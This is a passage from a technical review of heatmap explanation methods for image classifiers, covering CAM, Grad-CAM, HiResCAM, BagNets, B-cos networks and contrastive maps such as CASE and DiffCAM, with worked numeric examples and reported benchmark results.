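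In 2015 this exactness came with some loss of accuracy. Most popular networks ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling and retrained the networks on 1.3 million photographs. The share of images for which the top-ranked class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. The increase was largest for AlexNet, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced the error to 44.9%. Many later designs, including ResNets and DenseNets, already end in global average pooling, so their users can compute the map without changing the network.

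### Grad-CAM and what it discards

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps for networks such as VGG-16 without altering or retraining them. A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight that links a channel to a class. They therefore estimated one by averaging the gradient of the logit over the channel's positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

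L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

In a network with global average pooling, raising one activation in channel k by a small amount changes the channel's average by 1/Z of that amount and the logit by wₖ/Z of it. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ = wₖ/Z and the sum inside the ReLU is M(i, j)/Z. Grad-CAM thus gives the CAM map with its negative values set to zero, scaled by 1/Z. This factor disappears when the software rescales the map for display.

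The ReLU discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative positions probably belong to other objects in the photograph. When they left out the ReLU, the error in locating objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. That is a good reason to keep the ReLU for locating objects, but it makes the map a worse explanation of the score, because the discarded negative terms are part of the sum and can keep an image below the decision threshold. Maps are also usually rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, which removes the total, so maps for logits of 2 and 20 can look identical.

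Averaging the gradient also discards any difference in how the same feature affects the class score at different positions. In a small example, the last convolutional layer outputs two channels on a two-by-two grid, and a single fully connected layer with zero bias then gives each channel a separate weight at each position.

| Position | Channel 1: activation × weight | Channel 2: activation × weight | Part in the logit | Grad-CAM |
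|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 × 2 | 0 × 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 × 0 | 1 × (−2) | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 × 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The logit is 6 + 4 − 2 + 0 = 8. The average weight is 0.5 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, so the Grad-CAM map is half of channel 1. It marks the bottom right as strongly as the top left, although both weights at the bottom right are zero, so no activation there could change the logit. It also leaves the top right blank, although that position contributed half of the logit.

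### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid the problem by leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j).

When one fully connected layer follows the convolutions, the gradient at each position equals the weight at that position. In the example, H therefore gives 6, 4, −2 and 0, which are the terms of the logit. By the same argument, H is exact, apart from the bias, for every network that ends this way.

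HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last layer's features instead of the pixels. If several fully connected layers follow the convolutions, it can therefore miss evidence that the score no longer responds to. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that they have no guarantee for such networks, and recommend that sensitive applications use a network for which the proof holds.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also give the same map in many common networks. In a standard ResNet or DenseNet, both match CAM at the last convolutional layer once the ReLU and rescaling have been applied to all three. Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare the methods. They measured the distance between each map and the locations that the network had used. The distance was 0 for HiResCAM on all twenty object classes and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM. The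 HiResCAM result follows from the proof, since the terms of the logit served as the true locations, but the Grad-CAM distances show that its maps depart from those terms in practice.

Grad-CAM's errors can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. In one photograph, its map suggested the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had contributed. For a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for two lung findings on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs.

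People comparing the maps by eye may well prefer the less accurate one. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin argue that outlines should never be used to test an explanation. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map must highlight the tracks, so it will overlap poorly with the outline of the train.

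### Other ways to weight the channels

Several later methods keep the weighted sum of channels but change the weights. Grad-CAM++ counts only positive gradients and weights them using second and third derivatives, which is meant to help when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. Score-CAM enlarges each channel to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, and weights the channel by the class score of the masked image, so it needs no gradients. LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each position its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero first. In the two-channel example it would give 6, 4, 0 and 0.

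Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested what happens when a method applies one weight to a whole channel. They trained a version of VGG-16 with the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature grid to the rest of the network fixed at zero. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network was still a realistic classifier, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

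They then made 100 composite photographs with one animal above the band and another of the same species inside it. They scored each heatmap from 0 to 100 by dividing its magnitude inside the band by its magnitude over the whole image, where magnitude is the square root of the summed squares. A correct map would score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7, Grad-CAM++ 28.8 and Score-CAM 19.9. Only HiResCAM scored 0.

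This is stronger evidence than the distance measurements, because the researchers knew from the network's design which pixels it could not use. It also shows the limits of the standard sanity checks, in which researchers randomise the network and see whether the map changes. Grad-CAM passes these checks but still highlights animals that had no influence on the decision.

### From the last layer to the pixels

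HiResCAM had a different fault in the same experiment. Its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network was cut off from only the bottom 24%. Pixels between the two boundaries could affect the class score through features at positions higher up, and the map placed their evidence there.

The same thing can happen with any map of the last layer. The receptive field of a position is the area of the input that can affect it. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives the receptive field of a ResNet-50 as 427 by 427 pixels, which is larger than the usual input of 224 by 224, so the features at one position can depend on almost any part of the photograph. If a network detected a cat's ears through a feature located over the cat's shoulder, the class activation map would mark the shoulder. The map would still be exact, because the feature at that position supplied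 that part of the logit.

Enlarging the map adds a second approximation. A 7 by 7 grid has one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, and the software interpolates between these values. This assumes that the evidence at each position came from the pixels directly beneath it. Draelos and Carin consider the step acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships, which is reasonable to expect of trained networks but isn't part of the proof. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because the proof covers only the last layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became steadily worse at locating objects when applied to earlier layers.

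### The argument for building readable networks

Some researchers change the network instead of improving the maps. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, argue that deep networks are hard to explain because the effect of one part of an image on a hidden unit depends on many other parts, and the effect of that unit on the output depends on many other units. A heatmap made after training reduces these interactions to one number per pixel. If the designer restricts the network so that the class score is a simple sum of evidence from known image regions, the map shows the terms of that sum, and its faithfulness doesn't need to be tested.

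Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) add in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that work on explaining existing networks has often focused on how good the maps look, which can make them less faithful. They argue that an explanation must summarize the calculation accurately and be understandable to people. The linear form of a ReLU network is already an accurate summary, but its weights usually look like noise.

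The main argument against readable networks is that they may be less accurate, so the case for them depends heavily on how much accuracy is lost. Selvaraju and colleagues presented Grad-CAM as a way to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because it leaves the best available network unchanged. A readable network also can't explain why a different classifier, already in use, made a particular decision.

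### BagNets

BagNets, the networks that Brendel and Bethge built, keep the arithmetic of the class activation map and shrink the receptive field. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions, with 1 by 1 convolutions, which do not. Each position in the last layer then depends on a patch of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels square, depending on the version. A linear classifier computes a class logit s(xₚ) for every patch xₚ, and the image's logit is the average over all N patches:

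S = (1/N) Σₚ s(xₚ).

Because the patches overlap, each contribution belongs to a patch, not to a single pixel. However, the evidence for that contribution can come only from inside the patch that the map marks.

With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it reached 80.5%, the same as AlexNet. The best classifiers of this kind before deep learning, which counted small local features, reached about 75%. The VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, a 2014 design, reached 89.1%. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, the network they derive from, because they process the image at a higher resolution. They handle about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

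Brendel and Bethge used the patch scores to find out what the network had learned. It recognised the class "tench", a large fish, partly from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith" because the edges of some cucumber slices looked like those of green apples. A class activation map could have highlighted the right area in either case, but it could not have ruled out that the evidence came from elsewhere in the image.

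Because a BagNet's logit adds up over regions, masking or otherwise changing several regions that are far enough apart shifts the logit by exactly the sum of their individual effects. This property is also the most serious objection to BagNets. The network takes no account of how parts fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

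How much this matters depends on whether ordinary networks use the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge masked many separate regions of the images given to VGG-16 and found that parts more than about 30 pixels apart barely interacted. When they scrambled photographs into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so a BagNet is a better stand-in for VGG-16 than for a ResNet-152.

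They also used BagNet heatmaps to choose which patches to hide from other networks. They masked the 100 highest-ranked patches, each 8 by 8 pixels, and measured the average probability that ResNet-50 gave its leading class. It was 0.26 with the 17-pixel BagNet's ranking and 0.49 with a ranking from integrated gradients computed on ResNet-50 itself. This suggests that both networks rely on similar local details. However, the BagNet heatmap does not explain ResNet-50's decision, because it was computed without using ResNet-50.

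Brendel and Bethge define interpretability by how evidence from patches combines into a decision. BagNets make only this last step easy to follow, because a deep network still determines the score of each patch. *This actually looks like that* describes a later design, Proto-BagNet, that partly addresses this limitation. It uses a BagNet to extract features and compares them with learned prototypes, which are typical patches that stand for a class. Earlier prototype networks built on ResNet-50 had a receptive field of 427 pixels, so a supposedly local match could draw on the whole image.

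### B-cos networks

B-cos networks place no limit on the receptive field. Their designers changed the basic operation of the neuron so that the whole network, from pixels to logit, amounts to one linear map for each image. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos neuron first scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then reduces the output when the input points in a different direction:

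output = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

The cosine is 1 when the input and weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1, the neuron is linear. With B = 2, an input of length 1 gives an output of 0.81 if the cosine is 0.9 and 0.09 if it is 0.3, so a threefold difference in cosine becomes a ninefold difference in output. The output never exceeds the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only when the input and weights are aligned.

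For a given image, the cosine term is just a number that rescales the neuron's weights. Each layer is therefore a matrix that depends on its input, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x). The logit of class c is

S(x) = Σᵢ W(x)꜀ᵢ xᵢ,

and the terms of this sum are the contribution map. It starts at the pixels, so it needs no enlargement. Attention layers fit the scheme too, because they also multiply their input by a matrix that depends on the input.

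The weights of a B-cos network are readable because of its training as well as the formula. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, and to produce one, neurons throughout the network have to align with the patterns that identify that class. When Böhle and colleagues drew the weights as colour images, the images resembled the objects in the photographs. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the approach to networks that process graphs, points out that a ReLU network also has an exact linear form, but that its weights at a given input do not generally align with that input.

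Two further choices address problems that affect other heatmaps. The network receives each colour value r together with 1 − r, so a black pixel has nonzero inputs and can contribute to the score. The classifier also applies a separate sigmoid to each class, with a fixed offset and scale T, so each class's probability depends only on its own logit. For a thousand classes, a decision threshold of τ = 0.7 requires total contributions of about 7.8T, and τ = 0.9 requires about 9.1T. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributes to a total that the user can compare directly with the threshold.

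The cost in accuracy varies widely. Böhle and colleagues compared B-cos versions of many networks with ordinary ones on ImageNet, counting only the top-ranked class:

| Network | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% |
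| Vision transformer, base | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Vision transformer, large, with four convolutional layers at the start | 77.9% | 77.8% |

The B-cos version of ResNet-50 loses almost no accuracy, while that of the smallest transformer loses ten points. The researchers attribute the gap for ConvNeXt partly to a training procedure that its designers had tuned for the ordinary version. They also found that removing the biases from ordinary convolutional networks usually lowered their accuracy to about the B-cos level or below, so much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from having no biases.

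Larger values of B make the maps clearer but eventually reduce accuracy. *B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that in a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while the maps became better at locating the right object.

Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. The B-cos ResNet-50's own maps scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The results show that the B-cos maps separate classes well, although the test favours clean maps because the researchers built the grids from photographs that the networks classified correctly and with the highest confidence.

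### Objections to B-cos networks

An exact map can still be hard to interpret. Böhle and colleagues found that some B-cos networks used the edges of the image to add a large positive amount to the logits of all classes, then used the object to subtract from the wrong ones. The maps were accurate, so they highlighted the top edge of every photograph. Subtracting the average map of all classes made the objects visible again, but the researchers preferred to change the training targets so that training rewarded the network less for collecting evidence against the wrong classes. This suggests that a network designed to be interpretable also needs a suitable training objective.

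Completeness does not hold in the transformer versions, because a vision transformer adds a learned position code to each patch, and part of the logit comes from these codes rather than from any pixel. Böhle and colleagues saw no harm to the maps in their tests, but they left a design without the codes to future work.

Another limitation is that W(x) is the right matrix for only one image, so masking a region changes the matrix as well as the input. Hiding a region that contributes 3 to the logit may therefore lower the logit by more or less than 3. In a BagNet, the effect of hiding a region does not depend on distant parts of the image. B-cos networks can respond to how the parts of an object fit together, but the tradeoff is that their maps describe the calculation for the complete image, not the effect of removing a region.

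B-cos networks no longer have to be trained from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert trained convolutional networks and vision transformers into B-cos form, then train them further. The converted networks were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch and often more accurate, with much less training. They also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, and report competitive accuracy on classes it had not been trained to recognise. However, conversion changes the weights, so the maps explain the converted network, not the original.

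## Explaining one class against another

The maps described so far each explain a single class score. Some researchers argue that, because a softmax classifier compares scores, evidence for a class must favor it over the other classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes maps that answer "Why P?", where P is the predicted class, from contrastive explanations, and places Grad-CAM in the first group.

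In the four-patch example, the cat map is F = 2, E = 2, W = 1, C = 0, and the dog map is F = 2, E = 0, W = 0, C = 1. Fur (F) is a top patch in both maps, although it favors neither class. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives the margin map, F = 0, E = 2, W = 1, C = −1.

*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) builds maps of this kind for convolutional networks by replacing the single logit in Grad-CAM's formula with a difference between logits.

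### Margins and softmax gradients

The gradient of the softmax probability leads to the same map. With two classes, the cat probability p changes with the cat's margin m at the rate p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives, for any pixel or patch x,

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂m/∂x.

The gradient of the probability is therefore the gradient of the margin multiplied by the same number at every pixel. In the example, that number is 0.105, and the map is F = 0, E = 0.210, W = 0.105, C = −0.105. The dog probability is 1 − p, so its map has the same values with the signs reversed. This is why the probability maps for pairs of bird species in the study by Eriksson and colleagues were almost complementary.

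With more than two classes, each rival's gradient counts in proportion to its strength. For a target class t,

∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × (∂zₜ/∂x − Σₛ αₛ ∂zₛ/∂x), where αₛ = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Both sums include only the rivals, so αₛ is the probability that rival s would have if the target class were excluded. Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022, and Eriksson and colleagues set out to reproduce it.

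To see how the weights work, suppose the classifier has a third class, "car", whose logit is 3 for every image. The dog logit is also 3, so each rival has a weight of 0.5. The weighted map for "cat" is then F = 1, E = 2, W = 1, C = −0.5. Fur reappears in the explanation because it favours "cat" over "car", even though it doesn't separate "cat" from "dog".

Piland and colleagues compare three ways to combine the rivals' logits into one number to subtract from the target's logit: the mean, the maximum, and log-sum-exp, a smooth compromise. They recommend the mean for networks with many classes, because an average over hundreds of logits varies little, and they report that it can reproduce Grad-CAM's maps. Eriksson and colleagues also found that maps with a mean rival were extremely similar to maps with no rival. This similarity is a drawback when the goal is to contrast classes. Most of a thousand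 classes are unrelated to a given photograph, so their average carries very little information about the one or two that came close to winning.

Log-sum-exp has a firmer basis because subtracting it from the target's logit gives, up to a constant, the log odds of the class, log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of the log odds uses exactly the weights αₛ above. The resulting map is proportional to the probability map but lacks its factor p(1 − p), so it does not fade when the classifier is nearly certain. Log odds also fit the decision rule, since a probability of at least 0.7 is equivalent to log odds of at least about 0.85.

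Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the contrast matters to the network's output. They first changed the pixel values very slightly in the direction that each map indicated. Following the weighted map or the map with the strongest rival raised the class probability and the accuracy, while following the plain logit map or the mean version raised the logit. Most of this follows from the calculus, so their second experiment is more informative. They took bird photographs in which the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1, kept only the areas that a Grad-CAM map marked as favouring the runner-up, and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the weighted one, so the areas on the weighted map were enough, on average, to reverse the ranking.

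Eriksson and colleagues only partly reproduced the original results. They had to correct one of the original equations and the reported size of the pixel changes. Their heatmaps also had much larger negative areas than the published ones, and they could not find out why because the original paper did not describe its drawing method in enough detail.

### Contrastive relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network, can produce maps that barely depend on the class. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) made maps for each photograph's top three classes and for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for different classes were almost identical within each photograph.

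They attribute the similarity between explanations for different classes to which neurons can receive relevance. A ReLU that outputs zero receives none, and a max-pooling step passes relevance only to the largest value in its region. Both depend on the image, not the target class, so relevance reaches nearly the same pixels whichever class the user asks about. Their variant of the rule also ignores negative weights above the first layer, which removes another way for the explanations to differ.

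They address this by passing the target's score back through the network twice, first from the target class and then from an opposing concept, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra". They build the opposing concept either from all the other classes, which share the score equally, or from an imaginary class whose final-layer weights are the target's with the signs reversed. They then subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero. The maps need no rescaling before the subtraction because relevance propagation conserves total relevance, so both have the same sum.

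In the four-patch example, the dog would start with the cat's score of 5 instead of its own 3, which gives the fur 3.33 and the collar 1.67. The difference is F = −1.33, E = 2, W = 1, C = −1.67, and after clipping only the ears and whiskers remain. The fur's negative value results only from raising the dog's score, although the clipped map looks right. With "dog" as the target, the same calculation gives the fur 0.8 and the collar 1, so the fur appears as evidence for the dog over the cat. The values before clipping always add to zero, so the map cannot account for the margin.

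In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the ordinary maps marked both animals whichever class was being explained, while the contrastive maps marked only the animal of that class. Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch at each map's highest point and measured how far the correct class's output fell. On AlexNet it fell by 0.162 for ordinary relevance propagation and by 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG-16 the gain was much smaller, from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391, and guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, produced a larger fall of 0.448. Gu and colleagues count guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps do not depend on the class, so a large fall on this test does not show that a map is class-specific.

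They concede that similar classes still get similar maps. This is probably because the rival is every other class, and one similar class among 999 has little influence on the second map.

### Pointwise mutual information

Masking methods can be contrastive without any subtraction of maps, provided that they record a softmax probability. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, compare the probability of a class with and without each patch:

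PMI = log₂ [ p(class, whole image) / p(class, image without the patch) ].

The result is the pointwise mutual information between the patch and the class, in bits. It is negative when the patch makes the class less likely.

The method resembles prediction difference analysis, in which Zintgraf and colleagues average over plausible replacements for a removed patch. Yi and colleagues generate the replacements with a neural network that predicts each 8 by 8 patch from the area around it, because unrealistic replacements distort the result. In one photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, filling a patch of background with samples from the older statistical model lowered the class probability from 0.44 to 0.16, while filling part of the bird lowered it only to 0.19.

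With a neutral stand-in, the cat map in the four-patch example is F = 0, E = 0.82, W = 0.27, C = −0.11. The fur correctly scores zero. The collar looks almost irrelevant because the cat probability is already 0.881, so removing the collar can raise it only slightly. On the dog map, the collar scores 1.33. The log odds that Zintgraf and colleagues use avoid this asymmetry by giving the collar and the whiskers equal and opposite values.

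Negative values in the map for a class can explain why the classifier did not choose that class. VGG-19 labelled a photograph of an ox "hartebeest", an antelope. In the map for "ox", the animal's face had positive values and its horns had negative ones. In the map for "hartebeest", the horns had positive values. Yi and colleagues note that every hartebeest in the training photographs had horns, while some of the oxen did not. As a check, they removed the negative regions from many images, and the probability of the leading class rose on average.

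### DiffCAM

Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, compare the image with a group of other images instead of comparing two logits. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over its positions, which gives a list of features z for the image, and they do the same for the reference images, whose mean is μ. The channel weights are

w = S⁻¹(z − μ),

where S measures how much the reference images vary among themselves. The heatmap is the sum of the channels with these weights. Roughly, a channel counts for a lot if the image differs from the group on it by more than the members of the group differ from one another.

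Li and colleagues use the example of a language test to argue for explaining one class against another. A classifier that predicts passes and failures relies mainly on writing scores, so a gradient would attribute any failure to writing. But if a student writes as well as those who passed and reads much worse, the difference between them is in reading.

The explanation depends on which group the image is compared with. Comparing it with all other classes gives a general explanation, comparing it with one other class shows how it differs from that class, and comparing it with its own class shows how it is unusual. For example, when misread handwritten zeros were compared with ordinary zeros, the maps marked breaks in the loop and stray strokes.

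The method's weakness is that w does not depend on the classifier's final weights. Suppose the cat in the four-patch example also wore a bell, which had a weight of zero in both logits. If few of the dogs in the reference group wore bells, the map would mark the bell, even though the bell could not affect the decision. The published results do not rule this out. For pairs of similar bird species, the marked regions scored 0.20 for matching the body parts that annotators had listed as different, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for three earlier methods. This score measures how well the map finds the differences between the birds, which may not be what the classifier used.

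### CASE

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) returns to the gradients of the logits and chooses the rival classes based on the classifier's past mistakes. The method has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on held-out images and build a confusion matrix, a table of how often images of each class receive each label. For the target class, take the three classes with which the classifier most often confuses it.
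2. Compute the gradient γ of the target's logit with respect to the last convolutional layer's activations. Compute the same gradient for the three contrast classes and average them to get γ̄.
3. Subtract from γ the part that points in the direction of γ̄:
 γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄.
4. Use γ⊥ to weight the activations, add up the channels, set negative values to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

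Here ⟨γ, γ̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖γ̄‖² is the sum of the squared entries of γ̄. In the four-patch example, γ = (2, 2, 1, 0), and with the dog as the only contrast class, γ̄ = (2, 0, 0, 1). Then ⟨γ, γ̄⟩ = 4 and ‖γ̄‖² = 5, so the method subtracts 0.8 times the dog's gradient. The result is F = 0.4, E = 2, W = 1, C = −0.8, and the final step removes the collar.

The fur keeps a small positive value because projection, unlike a margin, subtracts only part of the rival's gradient. The amount it subtracts depends on how much the two gradients have in common. If the fur had a weight of 0 in both logits, all the probabilities would stay the same, but the gradients would have nothing in common and the collar's value would change from −0.8 to 0. If the weight were 50, the fur would get 0.02 and the collar almost −1. CASE maps, like single-logit maps, can therefore differ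 between classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image.

Projection can also leave almost nothing if the target and its rivals have nearly parallel gradients. In all 4,774 maps that Williamson and colleagues checked, the remainder was at least one ten-thousandth of the original gradient. None of these maps was empty, then, but a remainder of only 1% would have passed the check, and rescaling it for display would make it look like a strong signal.

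### Testing class sensitivity

Williamson and colleagues also propose a test of class sensitivity, the degree to which a map changes with the target class. For each image, they make a map for each of the top two predicted classes, take the top 5% of pixels in each map, and record the proportion that the two sets share. A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test rejects the null hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of 5% would share only about 5% of their pixels.

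They compared CASE with five methods that also weight the channels of a convolutional layer. Four of these appeared in the previous section. The fifth, Ablation-CAM, weights each channel by the fall in the class score without it. For each of four networks, the researchers drew 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. The results on ImageNet were as follows:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
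|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

Most of the failures are clear. On ResNet-50, the p-values for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM were all about 1, which means the overlaps were mostly above 50%. The study also used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but gives results for it only on DenseNet-201. Every method passed on all five copies of that network, each trained from a different random starting point.

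DenseNet-201's good results depend on which layer is used. Only CASE and Score-CAM still passed when the researchers switched from the network's last convolution to the normalisation layer just before the final pooling. A method can therefore look class-sensitive or not on the same network depending on the choice of layer, which many users leave at its default.

Low overlap is necessary for maps to separate two classes, but it does not show that either map is right. The margin map for "cat over dog" is the exact negative of the map for "dog over cat", so their top pixels would differ in any network, even if the maps were noise. CASE has a similar advantage when the top two predicted classes are often confused with each other, because it then partly removes the other class's gradient from each map. Score-CAM passes the test on ResNet-50 even though Williamson and colleagues describe its maps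 there as often visually identical or missing.

The second test was meant to cover this gap. The researchers masked the top 5% of pixels on each method's map and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability, on the assumption that a faithful map marks the pixels the prediction depends on. On ConvNeXt, the average drop was 0.205 for CASE, significantly more than for Ablation-CAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169) and about the same as for Score-CAM (0.206). The differences on DenseNet and ResNet were not significant. On VGG, CASE's drop of 0.132 was significantly smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. Williamson and colleagues also list Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but they report a drop of only 0.102 for it, which is smaller than CASE's.

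CASE is therefore only about as good as the other methods at finding influential pixels, although a contrastive map should capture what changes a softmax probability. Williamson and colleagues argue that the regions unique to a class are not always those whose removal lowers its probability most. In the example with the car, masking the fur lowers the cat probability from 0.787 with all patches visible to 0.468, because "car" then becomes about as probable as "cat". A map that contrasts the cat only with the dog leaves out the evidence that keeps the probabilities of the other classes low.

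### When two classes share evidence

The main objection to the overlap test is that the maps for two classes can overlap and both be correct. As the previous section explained, Grad-CAM applied to the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet shows the positive terms of the logit, up to a scale factor. If the maps for the two leading classes peak in the same place, both logits got their largest contributions there. Any fault lies in using a map of a single logit to explain one class against another.

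Williamson and colleagues say that maps for unrelated labels, such as "airplane" and "barbell", should differ more than maps for related ones, such as "terrier" and "poodle", but their test applies the same 50% standard to every pair. The second predicted class is often closely related to the first, and most of the evidence for two dog breeds may well lie on the same head. Heatmaps also show only where the evidence is. If one breed's logit responds to the shape of the ears and another's to their colour, two accurate maps will mark the same pixels for different reasons.

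Some contrastive maps also overlap. In an example from Yi and colleagues, a snow leopard's face has positive mutual information with both "snow leopard" and "tiger", the two leading classes. This would be impossible with only two classes, but with a thousand, the face can raise the probability of both while lowering that of others. In a photograph of a scuba diver near a coral reef, however, each object supported its own class and counted against the other.

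Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Peter Parker or Spiderman?*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They ask whether two predicted labels rest on different objects or are two guesses about the same one. Two labels with probabilities p₁ and p₂ are "δ-disjoint" if there are two separate sets of pixels that behave as follows:

- Blacking out the first set lowers the first label to at most δp₁ and leaves the second at (1 − δ)p₂ or more.
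- Blacking out the second set does the same with the labels exchanged.

The labels are "δ-overlapping" if no such pair of sets exists but blacking out a single set lowers both labels to at most δ times their original values. The method finds the sets by dividing the image into segments, ranking them by integrated gradients for each label, and blacking them out in order.

With δ = 0.2, VGG-16 gave one photograph probabilities of 0.513 for "baseball" and 0.484 for "ballplayer". Blacking out 19 segments lowered "baseball" to 0.098 and raised "ballplayer" to 0.797. The researchers also found a corresponding set of segments for "ballplayer", so the two labels depended on different parts of the image. In another photograph, the network gave 0.628 to "Rhodesian ridgeback" and 0.160 to "Labrador retriever". Blacking out nine segments lowered these to 0.0008 and 0.0135, so both labels depended on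 the same dog. For this photograph, a test that penalised overlapping maps would penalise a correct explanation.

Anyone with access to the classifier can check a claim that two labels are disjoint by blacking out the two sets of pixels and reading the probabilities. A claim that they overlap is much harder to check because it requires ruling out every disjoint pair, and the number of possible pairs grows exponentially with the number of segments. Finding pixels that lower both probabilities is not enough, since blacking out the entire image would usually do that. Mummani and colleagues use a faster search that can miss some pairs. They also report that the method often fails for labels with very low probabilities. In one case it found separate pixels for "moving van" in a photograph without a van, so a label can be wrong even if its pixels are disjoint from another label's.

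### The choice of rival

Every contrastive map also depends on the class used for comparison. In the example with three classes, the fur gets a value of 0 when cat is compared with dog, 2 when it is compared with car, and 1 when it is compared with the weighted mixture of both. All three values are correct, but a user who sees only a heatmap labelled "cat" can't tell which comparison it shows.

CASE chooses contrast classes based on the classifier's average behaviour. If a classifier most often confuses cats with lynxes, foxes and raccoons, CASE will contrast a cat with those three, even in a photograph where the only serious alternative was "dog". Williamson and colleagues found that using one, three, five or ten contrast classes made little difference to either test, but this does not show whether the chosen classes were right for each image. They also warn that the confusion matrix may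 be unreliable when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

The softmax weights avoid this problem because they come from the image itself and give the most weight to the classes that came closest. They are also the natural choice for deciding whether the cat probability reaches τ, since they describe what changes that probability. They are less suited to comparisons with a specific class. Someone who wants to know why the label was not "dog" needs the margin over the dog class, even if it was only the fifth most probable.

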